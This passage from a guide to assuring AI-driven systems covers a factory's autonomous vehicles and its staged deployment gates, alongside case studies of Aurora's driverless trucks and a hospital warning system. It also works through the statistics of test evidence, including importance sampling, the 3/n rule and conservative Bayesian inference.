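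A distance can also take any value between those tested, so every coverage claim needs an assumption about the values in between. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they place tests closer together where the cases are harder. From this they calculate a confidence level for the whole scenario. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The 95% confidence they report for 36 cases therefore depends heavily on an assumption that the tests did not check. The assumption is reasonable for distance and speed, which affect braking smoothly, but much weaker for what a camera sees, as the reflective strips showed.

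### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Suppose the factory runs 200 tests of each scenario in which the network could miss someone. This leaves out scenario 5, where the problem is a false detection. The site also counts how often each situation occurs.

| Scenario | Misses in 200 tests | Encounters a year | Expected misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the floor | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Worker from behind a rack | 2 | 500 | 5 |
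| Group of visitors | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Reflective clothing at night | 8 | 100 | 4 |
| Open aisle by day | 0 | 48,995 | 0 |
| Total | 30 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 9.5 |

The network passed 97% of the tests. If it also missed 3% of people in use, it would miss 1,500 a year. Weighting the miss rate in each scenario by the number of encounters gives 9.5 misses a year, just inside the limit of 10. The pass rate depends on the mix of tests. If the team removed the tests with a person on the floor, the pass rate would rise to almost 99% without any change to the network.

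The 9.5 is not reliable either, because nearly all encounters are of the easiest kind. A network that missed 1 person in 1,000 in the open aisle would have an 82% chance of passing all 200 tests there, yet it would miss 49 more people a year. The factory therefore also needs its 15,000 ordinary encounters.

The total also gives every miss the same weight, however harmful. Someone lying on the floor cannot step out of the way, so a vehicle that fails to stop will almost certainly cause a serious injury. If the scanner fails to detect 1 in 1,000 of the people on the floor whom the network misses, there will be one such injury in 2,000 years, which uses half of the factory's total allowance. If the scanner's beam passes above people lying flat, it will detect none of them, and there will be one such injury every two years. The assurance case therefore needs a separate limit for this scenario,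 even though the average looks acceptable.

Liu and colleagues reported scenario results and crash rate separately when they tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of 14 types of scenario, such as following another car and stopping at a red light. The crash rate can't be calculated from those results, so they estimated it in a separate simulation of continuous traffic. It was about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

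### Searching for rare failures

Weighting also lets a team test dangerous cases more often than they occur and still estimate the real failure rate, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a person appears between 2 and 3 metres ahead in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the network misses 1 in 20 of these people and nobody else. Its true miss rate is then 1 in 20,000 encounters. In 10,000 simulated encounters with the natural mix, the team would expect only ten close cases and would most likely see no misses.

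The team could instead make half of the 10,000 runs close cases, in which case it would see about 250 misses. Close cases are now 500 times as common as in reality, so each of them gets a weight of 1/500:

estimated miss rate = 250 × 1/500 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 20,000

Without the weights, the answer would be 1 in 40.

The other 5,000 runs guard against being wrong about where misses occur. Each has a weight of almost 2, because ordinary cases are about half as common in the test as in reality. One unexpected miss among them would therefore raise the estimate fivefold, to about 1 in 4,000. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends keeping some ordinary runs to guard against this error. The article also warns that the result depends on the assumed mix of cases. If close cases really make up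 1 in 200 encounters, the true miss rate is 1 in 4,000, and the weighted estimate is only a fifth of that. The paper behind the article, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), also derives an upper limit on the failure probability, but that limit depends on the same assumption.

A traffic simulation has far more parameters than this example. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should do something dangerous. Otherwise, the cars behaved like those in recordings of real traffic. The researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, since it learns nothing about crashes from most driving.

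In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car under test crashed about once in 6 million tests in natural traffic and once in 310 in the dangerous traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in natural traffic but only about 91,000 in dangerous traffic, or about 2,100 times fewer. This comparison excludes the effort of training the traffic. Later trials, which used a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks, reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other.

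Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied the method outside driving, to small language models, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They report that, for outputs rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling.

### When to believe a simulator

All these estimates describe a simulated world. Liu and colleagues checked theirs by comparing crash rates for human drivers, which were 2.93 per million miles in the simulation and 3.00 in Michigan's records. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because their method adjusts the simulated drivers' mistakes until the crashes match real statistics. The comparison also doesn't test how well the car detects other road users, because the researchers gave the driving software their true positions, a limitation they acknowledge. The factory could not do the same, because its tests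 check whether the network detects people in camera images.

Overall rates can also match because errors cancel out. A simulator might make crouching people too easy to detect and people in dim light too hard, yet still give the right average. The factory can find such errors with matched runs. It stages 40 encounters with a dummy, then recreates each one in simulation with the same distance, speed, light, clothing and posture. For each pair, the team compares how far away the dummy was when the network detected it.

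Suppose the real detections come 0.3 metres later on average, and 0.8 metres later in the worst pair. The vehicle needs 2 metres to stop, so a simulated detection at 2.5 metres might be too late in reality. The factory could accept simulated detections at 2.8 metres or more and repeat the closer ones with a dummy. The next pair could still disagree by more than 0.8 metres, so the team needs to add a margin to the 2.8 metres. It also needs to include the hardest conditions in its matched runs, because good agreement in daylight does not justify trusting the simulator at night. If the team adjusts the simulator to fit some of the pairs, it should test the adjusted simulator on others.

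### Situations nobody listed

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Listed tests cover the known scenarios. The remaining danger comes from unsafe scenarios that are still unknown, which no list can include.

Longer and less scripted tests can reveal some failures that a list of scenarios would miss. In continuous simulated traffic, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware sometimes stopped permanently in a small roundabout. A list of scenarios would probably have missed this fault, because it occurred only when another car edged in at one particular position relative to the tested car. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it. But simulated traffic contains only what its designers put in. For example, Feng and colleagues varied the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather.

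The factory can estimate how much it has left out by sorting the encounters from its trial into kinds. A method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the total number of encounters. If three kinds appeared once in 15,000 encounters, that chance is about 1 in 5,000, or ten encounters a year. The network may detect all ten people, but missing them all would use up its entire limit on misses. The estimate depends on how finely the team divides the encounters, and it no longer holds if the site changes, for example when the company issues new workwear.

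## Set the stages and the rules for moving up or down

No list of scenarios is complete, so some situations will first come up while the system is running. The factory can encounter most of them where nobody gets hurt if it tests in stages. Developers usually go through seven stages.

| Stage | What limits the harm | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The system controls nothing | How often the network errs on known inputs | How its actions would change what happens next |
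| Simulation | Collisions are virtual | Behaviour in thousands of combinations, including deadly ones | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Closed site | Barriers keep people out | Whether the real sensors, computers and brakes work together | How people behave when nobody has told them what to do |
| Silent trial | The outputs affect nothing | The error rate on the real mix of inputs | How people react to the outputs |
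| Supervised use | A person can take over | How people and the system affect each other | What would have happened if the person had not stepped in |
| Limited unsupervised use | Few units, low speed or a small area | Whether the system copes alone | Rare failures |
| Wider use | Fallbacks and monitoring | Rare failures and slow changes | How the system will do after the next change to it or to its surroundings |

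The order can vary. The factory can run its silent trial and closed-site tests at the same time, because neither depends on the other's results. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for software that chooses drugs for an irregular heartbeat: development on past records, tests on records from other places and later years, a silent trial, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing, and surveillance after release.

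The factory can keep its gates between stages, but it has to keep the earlier tests in working order after it moves on, because it will need them again for every update. Some testers object to treating stages as separate events, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes testing as a continuum, partly because developers change AI systems so often that the results of any one test soon go out of date.

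### What a silent trial finds

A system that does well on recorded data can fail once it runs on live inputs. Researchers built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. *The silent trial* reports that the model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when they ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction higher than a randomly chosen infant without one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

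The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial patients. The independent sets matter because a model repaired using one group of patients will do well on that group.

A silent trial has to run long enough to include ordinary variation. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where researchers predicted how long children with heart disease would stay. They stored the predictions for six months, hidden from clinicians, and calculated the results each month. The 1,052 admissions averaged about 175 a month, enough to reveal a sudden collapse in accuracy but not a small decline.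 If the outcome is rare or slow to appear, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome correlated with it.

The trial should also record problems other than inaccuracy, such as missing data and delays. In the factory, if a network recognises everyone but takes an extra half second to run on the vehicle's own computer, the vehicle travels another metre before it can react.

People continue to act during a silent trial, which can hide whether the system was right. If a doctor treats a patient in time, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. If a tractor driver brakes 4 metres from a worker whom the network has not yet reported, nobody knows whether the network would have reported the worker in time for the tractor to stop safely. The factory should decide in advance how to score such encounters, for example by reconstructing them in simulation. Aurora's *Driverless Safety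 Report 2025* (2025) describes this method for freight trucks. When a human operator takes control, engineers can replay the event to see what the truck would have done.

Only live use can show whether staff ignore a system's alerts or trust them too much, two risks that *TRIAGE* lists for medical programs.

### Raise one thing at a time

Once the AI begins to act, the factory can raise six things separately: how badly a failure could hurt someone, how many people are exposed, how much the vehicle does without a person in charge, its speed, the area it covers and the number of vehicles. Starting with empty carts rather than loaded ones, for example, makes a collision less severe without changing the other five.

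Speed also determines whether a human supervisor has time to intervene. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle that needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second needs about half a metre from 1 metre per second. If someone is 3 metres ahead, the faster vehicle can travel 1 metre before it has to brake, which gives the supervisor half a second to react. At half the speed, it can travel 2.5 metres, which gives the supervisor 2.5 seconds. The factory should therefore use its human supervisors as a fallback while the vehicles are slow, and stop counting on them for sudden encounters when the speed goes up.

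If the factory doubled the vehicle's speed and removed the supervisor in the same week, and the vehicle began to stop late, nobody would know which change was responsible. Raising one thing at a time avoids this. A team can also lower one thing while it raises another, so the factory can halve the speed when real people first replace the dummies. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, moved onto freeways only after years on slower streets.

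This method takes longer, and it does not reveal every problem that comes from a combination. For example, ten vehicles can block one another's view at a junction, a problem that does not arise with a single vehicle. The factory therefore has to add vehicles in steps and look for new problems at each step.

### Writing a gate

"Satisfactory performance in the aisle" is a poor gate, because almost any result could pass it. A usable gate names a measurable condition, the evidence for it, the person who decides, the events that stop the stage and the findings that send the system back. Suppose one vehicle has been driving at half speed in one aisle with a rider at the brake. Before removing the rider, the factory requires the following:

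- In 400 encounters, the network reports every person in time, and the rider never has to brake for someone.
- The evidence is the vehicle's log, compared with a record from radio tags of who was nearby, and a written explanation of every time the rider braked for any reason.
- The site's safety manager decides, and does not report to the head of production.
- Any contact with a person, missed person or scanner failure stops the vehicle that day. So does a request from any worker.
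- If the scanner fails to stop the vehicle for a person, testing returns to the empty hall. If engineers retrain the network, it returns to recorded data.

The condition counts encounters rather than days because a set number of days can pass with few people about. At 20 encounters a day, 400 encounters take 20 working days. These 400 encounters are meant to catch a large mistake in the argument. They are far too few to confirm a miss rate of 1 in 5,000, so the silent trial uses 15,000 encounters for that purpose.

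Suppose people behave so differently around a vehicle without a driver that the network misses 1 in 100 of them. In 400 encounters, the team would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one miss. If the scanner also failed on 1 in 100 of the missed people, and 1 in 10 of those failures caused a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries during the stage would be:

400 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.004

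With ten vehicles running for a year, the same mistake would produce 0.5 serious injuries, or one every two years.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK government framework, gives the go or no-go decision to senior owners and governance boards, who are accountable for the outcome. But senior people often have a delivery date to meet, which is another reason to write the condition down in advance.

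### The factory's stages and gates

The factory's first stage is in an empty hall at night, and its last has ten vehicles in shared aisles by day. The factory finishes the silent trial before stage 2.

| Stage | What is new | What limits the harm | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty hall at night | The vehicle drives itself | Locked doors, and only dummies in the hall | The scanner alone stops the vehicle in 3,000 runs at dummies, and the network meets its limit in every scenario |
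| 2. One shared aisle by day | Real people | A rider at the brake, half speed, one vehicle | 400 encounters without a missed person |
| 3. The same aisle | No rider | Half speed, one vehicle | Another 400, with people keeping as much distance as they kept from tractors |
| 4. The same aisle | Full speed | One vehicle, one aisle | Another 400, with every stop within 2 metres |
| 5. All aisles by day | A larger area | One vehicle | Another 400, at no more than 20 encounters a day |
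| 6. All aisles by day | Two vehicles, then five, then ten | The scanner and monitoring | 20 days without a missed person before each increase |

The 3,000 runs in stage 1 support the claim that the scanner fails for at most 1 in 1,000 of the people whom the network misses. Engineers disconnect the network for these runs and put the dummies where it has the most trouble, including flat on the floor. At 100 a night, the runs take 30 nights and fit within the 75 working days of the silent trial. Stages 2 to 5 take another 80 working days, and the steps with two and five vehicles take 40 more. The factory therefore needs at least 195 working days, or about nine months, before all ten vehicles drive themselves.

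It will probably take longer, because a network that exactly meets its limit of 1 miss in 5,000 still has a 27% chance of missing someone in the 1,600 encounters of stages 2 to 5. One miss should stop the stage, but it does not prove the network is inadequate. The team finds out what the missed person was doing, stages similar encounters in the hall, and repeats the stage if the network and scanner handle them within their limits. A second miss of the same kind means the network needs more training.

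The plan leaves out night driving. Fewer people are around at night, but the network may miss more of them, so the factory should make night driving a separate stage, again with a rider and at half speed.

### A hospital warning system

CHARTwatch warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient in general medicine is likely to deteriorate. The hospital first ran it silently, without sending staff any alerts. *From compute to care* describes the live system, in which a script collects patients' details, laboratory results and vital signs every hour and sorts the patients into risk groups. A high-risk result goes immediately to phones carried by the doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Doctors also see the risk groups in the software they use to organise their teams, and charge nurses receive a list by email twice a day.

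A silent trial could measure how well CHARTwatch predicted deterioration, but not whether anyone would act on its alerts. To find out, Verma and colleagues compared 19 months of live use, starting in November 2020, with the years before. Their study, one of those reviewed in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to other units that received no alerts.

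In general medicine, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% of admissions to 1.6%. They also fell in the comparison units, from 2.1% to 1.9%, so something other than the alerts may explain part of the improvement. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated a 21% lower risk of death, but the plausible range ran from 50% lower to 24% higher.

This is encouraging, but the alerts may have made no difference. A randomised trial, the fifth stage in the pathway for heart-rhythm drugs, would have given a clearer answer. Another hospital that adopts such a system on this evidence should first run it silently on its own patients, because a change of patients can badly affect accuracy, as it did with the kidney model. It could then introduce the alerts ward by ward in random order and compare the results.

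### Driverless trucks in Texas

Aurora, which makes a system that drives freight trucks, has published the framework for its safety cases and writes a separate case for each kind of use. For a truck with a human operator, the case includes claims about how the company trains operators and whether they can take control. Aurora drops those claims for a driverless truck, which has to reach a safe place by itself when something fails. Remote staff can send the truck guidance but cannot drive it.

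Aurora decides how much evidence a claim needs before collecting any, and dedicated safety staff then assess what is collected. Its measure of progress towards closing the driverless safety case had reached 97% by the end of October 2024, according to its *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations*. The company said that it would not launch until the case was complete, but it had already announced a launch for April 2025. The percentage is a poor guide to the remaining risk, because the last claims may be the hardest to close. Even a closed case can include failed tests, since Aurora's Safety Review Board may accept a risk that engineers have not removed. A reviewer should ask for the list of risks the board has accepted.

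Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that the company first completed more than 10,000 hauls over 3 million miles with operators on board, in a four-year pilot. Aurora then planned to go from two operators to one, then to an empty driverless truck, and then to a single driverless truck with paid loads.

Public roads provided few of the most dangerous encounters, so Aurora used a test track to collect data on people lying in the road. It also simulated fatal crashes involving trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. Its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash in 29 of them, and it avoided all 29 in the simulations. Like the factory's own incident records, these crashes include no mistakes that only an AI would make.

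Aurora began driverless truck service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) recounts that a couple of weeks later the truck manufacturer, Paccar, asked for observers to return to the cabs. OECD's *Aurora Advances Autonomous Trucking Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) attributes the request to concern about hardware rather than a malfunction of the AI. Aurora's leaders had decided to launch, but they needed the cooperation of a supplier that was less confident. A gate should name every company whose consent the next stage depends on.

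Aurora went on counting the miles as driverless. Its *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported more than 20,000 by the end of June, and its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported 100,000 by October. Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) put the total at 440,000 by June 2026. The company attributes no collisions to its system. But an observer was in the cab for most of these miles, and human drivers on American roads average more than 80 million miles per death, so 440,000 miles without a collision attributed to the system cannot show that the trucks are less likely to kill someone.

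Aurora widened its operating conditions in steps. In October 2025 it added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Bad weather had restricted driverless driving in Texas about 40% of the time that year, and a later software release allowed it in rain, fog and heavy wind, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). When Aurora started driving between Dallas and Laredo, it put operators back in the trucks on that route. It also temporarily reduced its fleet of ten driverless trucks, partly to free capacity for testing new routes.

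The next step made several changes at once. In July 2026, Aurora (2026) announced a second fleet with nobody behind the wheel. The new fleet had a different model of truck, new sensors and computers, and no observer, although the company had tested the equipment on a track. Transport Topics reported 25 trucks operating at the end of July and a target of about 200 by the end of the year. With eight times as many trucks, a shared fault would cause trouble eight times as often, so the company would have to detect it much faster to keep the harm at the same level.

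Regulators can impose stages of their own. California required Aurora to begin with drivers on board, regardless of its trucks' record in Texas. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the state's first permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

### Monitoring in wider use

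Wider use is the last stage of testing. It produces enough experience to reveal rare failures and tests the developer's predictions. Waymo (2025) says it compares its performance on the road with what it predicted before deployment. The factory predicts at most one serious injury in 1,000 years, so it would learn almost nothing by counting injuries. Instead, it attaches an indicator to each claim in its assurance case.

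| Claim | Indicator | What triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicles meet people at most 50,000 times a year | Encounters per month | More than 5,000 |
| The network misses at most 1 person in 5,000 | Times the scanner stops a vehicle for someone the network did not report | Four in one month |
| The scanner fails for at most 1 in 1,000 of the people the network misses | Monthly runs at dummies, and reports of near misses | Any failure |
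| When nothing stops the vehicle, at most 1 encounter in 10 causes a serious injury | Speed and load on every trip | Any trip above the approved speed or load |

The threshold of four misses in a month is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. A network exactly at its limit would miss about ten people a year and would reach four in one month by chance about once in eight years. If it became ten times worse, it would have a 97% chance of reaching four in the first month. If it became only twice as bad, the factory would take about a year on average to notice, so it should also check the annual total.

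Some indicators matter only when they change. A truck that brakes hard may be avoiding a crash. Aurora investigates when its trucks brake hard more or less often than expected.

The most dangerous encounters may not show up in the vehicle's log. If the network and the scanner both miss a worker who jumps clear, the vehicle drives on, and only the worker can report what happened. The factory needs a simple way to report near misses and a guarantee that nobody will be penalized for using it. Each report should record the time, the place, the software version and the claim it affects. Aurora protects employees who report safety concerns, and any employee can report a problem that might justify grounding the whole fleet.

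### Updates that send the system back

After a change, the system should return to the earliest stage whose evidence the change has undermined.

| Change | Return to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new layout for the dispatcher's screen | Ordinary software tests, plus a check with dispatchers | Nothing that controls the vehicle has changed |
| New workwear for employees | A silent trial, with a rider on vehicles already in use | The network will receive inputs it has not met |
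| Different brakes | The empty hall | The stopping distance may be longer |
| A retrained network | Recorded data, then simulation and a silent trial | Any of its answers may have changed |
| A new camera | Recorded data, then every later stage | The old recordings no longer represent what the network receives |
| A route across an outdoor yard | Recorded data, then every later stage | The operating conditions are new |

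DNV's *AssuranceOps* recommends connecting the assurance case to the software that builds and monitors the AI, so that an update or a detected problem prompts a review of the claims it affects. DNV expects this to save money, because the team can limit new assurance work to the affected modules. Limiting the work this way works well for brakes and screens, but less well inside a neural network, where retraining to improve one kind of detection can make another worse, so the whole network counts as the affected module.

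The factory can at least repeat the silent trial easily, because the old network continues to control the vehicles while the new one runs silently on the same images. But ten vehicles need 75 working days to collect 15,000 encounters, which allows about three updates a year. Testing each new network on stored recordings would be much faster, but if engineers keep choosing the network that does best on the same recordings, they will eventually choose one that suits those recordings and not necessarily the site. They should therefore use stored recordings only to reject bad updates, and test the remaining ones on fresh encounters before approving them.

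In medicine, a manufacturer can agree some changes with the regulator in advance, in what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, says how it will test each one and what result it will accept, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application.

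For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures might plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines and release the retrained version only if it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a test set kept from the developers. Extending the program from adults to children would fall outside the plan and need a new application, even if the program did well on children's images.

The factory has no regulator that approves each update, but it could agree a similar plan with an independent assessor. If misses reach four in a month after an update, the plan should require the factory to reinstall the previous network while engineers investigate. The evidence for that network still holds unless the site has changed since. If new workwear arrived in the same month, the vehicles should slow down and carry riders until the factory knows which change caused the misses.

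## Calculate what the test results show

Suppose the network detects everyone in time in all 15,000 encounters of the silent trial. Its real miss rate is probably still above zero. A network that misses 1 person in 50,000 would have a 74% chance of the same perfect result. The team therefore has to work out how high the real rate could be before a perfect result becomes very unlikely.

### The 3/n rule

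If the network misses each person with probability *p*, and one encounter has no influence on another, it detects *n* people in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers commonly look for the miss rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

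*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound. For 15,000 clean encounters it is 1 in 5,000, the limit the factory derived from its injury target. The same rule gives the 3,000 runs for testing the scanner, which may fail for at most 1 in 1,000 people. The 400 clean encounters at each of the factory's gates show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 133.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of a run without failures. It does not mean that the network has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose the factory tested 100 networks that all missed 1 person in 4,000. About two of them would complete the trial without a miss, and both would be inadequate.

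Many good networks would also fail the trial. A network that misses 1 person in 20,000, four times better than the limit, has only a 47% chance of passing without a miss. For a 90% chance, it would have to miss no more than about 1 person in 140,000. A team that expects its network to be only a few times better than the limit should plan a longer trial that allows some misses.

The injury calculation multiplies two tested figures, one for the network and one for the scanner. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a device that is over its limit, so the chance that at least one test wrongly passes a device may be nearly 10%. To keep the total to 5%, the factory could allow 2.5% for each test. The 3 in the rule then becomes 3.7, so the factory needs about 18,500 clean encounters and 3,700 scanner runs.

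### When the network misses someone

With one miss, the team asks how likely a network at its limit would be to miss at most one person:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

If the true miss rate is 1 in 5,000, the probability of seeing at most one miss falls to 5% at about 23,700 encounters. The probability of seeing no misses falls to 5% at about 15,000, so a single miss adds about 8,700 encounters to the trial, or about 44 working days.

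| Misses the plan allows | Encounters needed | Working days | Highest miss rate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 75 | 0 |
| 1 | 23,700 | 119 | 1 in 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 | 158 | 1 in 15,750 |
| 3 | 38,800 | 194 | 1 in 12,900 |

The team must choose a row before the trial starts. Suppose it plans for 15,000 encounters, sees one miss and extends the trial to 23,700. This gives a network just over its limit a second way to pass, and raises its total chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. A second extension, to 31,500, raises the chance to 9.4%. If the team were willing to extend the trial indefinitely, even a network exactly at the limit would eventually pass.

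A planned extension avoids this problem. For example, the factory could decide in advance to accept the network after 17,000 encounters with no misses, or after 26,700 with one miss. The total chance of passing a network over the limit then stays below 5%, but this plan requires 2,000 more encounters even if there are no misses.

Engineers who find a failure often prefer to fix its cause and start counting again from zero. This can be more lenient than keeping the failure in the record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss an example in which a program has to show a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. If every failure probability seemed equally likely before testing, the program needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if it fails once. If it fails on demand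 2,000 and the team starts again, it could pass after 6,602 in total. Starting again is reasonable if the repair worked, but the team may not know whether it did.

The factory needs a new trial after retraining the network, but a developer who gets a new trial after every miss will eventually pass one by luck. Even if retraining never improved a network at its limit, the network would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 trials. The assurance case should therefore list every failed trial as well as the successful one.

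### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Without the scanner, the network must miss no more than 1 person in 5 million. Under the 3/n rule, showing this requires 15 million encounters without a miss, which would take the factory 300 years. A hundred identical factories could collect them in three years, but if they let the vehicles drive themselves during that time, their workers would face the risk before the test had measured it.

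Driverless cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than other traffic on American roads. This distance is 3 divided by the American death rate, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes the report's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

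A commercial fleet can cover the distance much faster. If 3,000 taxis each drove 250 miles a day, they would take about a year, but their passengers and other road users would be taking part in the test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, because it would cause three deaths on average over that distance.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that some requirements are too strict for any feasible amount of testing to confirm. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that the immediate trigger was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. A program that failed 100 times as often would still have a 99% chance of running for 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, without a failure. A feasible test would therefore be unlikely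 to distinguish it from a program that met the requirement.

By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing, if nothing else is known about it. Even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

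### Adding what the team already knew

Bayesian inference combines test results with what engineers already know about a system. Before the test, the assessor describes how likely each possible failure rate seems, using a probability distribution called the prior. After the test, the assessor shifts probability towards the rates that make the results most likely. Few engineers could defend an exact probability for every possible rate, and when the test shows no failures, the answer may depend heavily on the prior.

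In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the rate is below this figure", instead of a full prior. The method then finds the prior that gives the worst result among those that fit these beliefs.

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to the RAND problem. They supposed that, before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. To become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

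The first assessor starts with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95%, or 19 to 1, the road test has to improve those odds by a factor of 2.1. The second assessor starts with 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, so the test has to improve them by a factor of 171. In the worst case, the alternative to a very safe car is one only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, which is hard to detect. Every 10 million miles without a death then improves the odds by about 11%, so the first assessor needs 70 million miles without a death and the second needs 480 million.

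By the same calculation, the factory could stop its silent trial after about 3,800 clean encounters if it were already 90% confident that the network missed no more than 1 person in 500,000. If it were only 10% confident, it would need 26,000. A reviewer should be suspicious of the shorter trial, because the 11,200 encounters it leaves out might reveal that the 90% confidence was mistaken.

### How far one stage supports the next

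At each gate, the factory has to decide only whether the next stage is likely to pass without harm, rather than predict the whole life of the vehicles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much one period of safe operation supports confidence in another. It builds on a formula from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013).

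The method starts with a prior confidence *P* that the system has no dangerous fault and so never causes a mishap. For the factory, a mishap is an encounter with a person in which nothing stops the vehicle. With probability 1 − *P*, the system has such a fault, which causes a mishap with an unknown probability on each demand.

Suppose the system has met *T* demands without a mishap, and the team wants to know its chance of meeting *k* times as many again. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the first *T*. Its chance of getting through those and the next *kT* as well is *x*ᵏ⁺¹. Counting both possibilities, the chance of a clean past is *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*, and the chance of a clean past and a clean future is *P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a clean future for a system with a clean past:

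(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest answer.

By the end of stage 5, the factory's vehicle has met 1,600 people. If the team was initially 90% confident that the vehicle had no dangerous fault, and *k* is 5, the next 8,000 encounters would go as follows.

| If there is a fault, it causes a mishap once in | Chance that a faulty vehicle passes the first 1,600 (*x*) | Chance of 8,000 more without a mishap |
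|---|---|---|
| 350 encounters | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 97.8% |
| 4,300 | 69% | 94.0% |
| 15,000 | 90% | 96.2% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 99.2% |

A frequent fault would almost certainly have appeared already, and a very rare one will probably not appear in the next 8,000 encounters. The worst case is a fault rare enough not to have appeared so far but common enough to appear soon. Even in this case, the chance of no mishap in those encounters is 94%, or 95% if the prior confidence is 0.92 instead of 0.90. The 8,000 encounters would cover the 20-day steps with two and five vehicles and the first 26 days with all ten.

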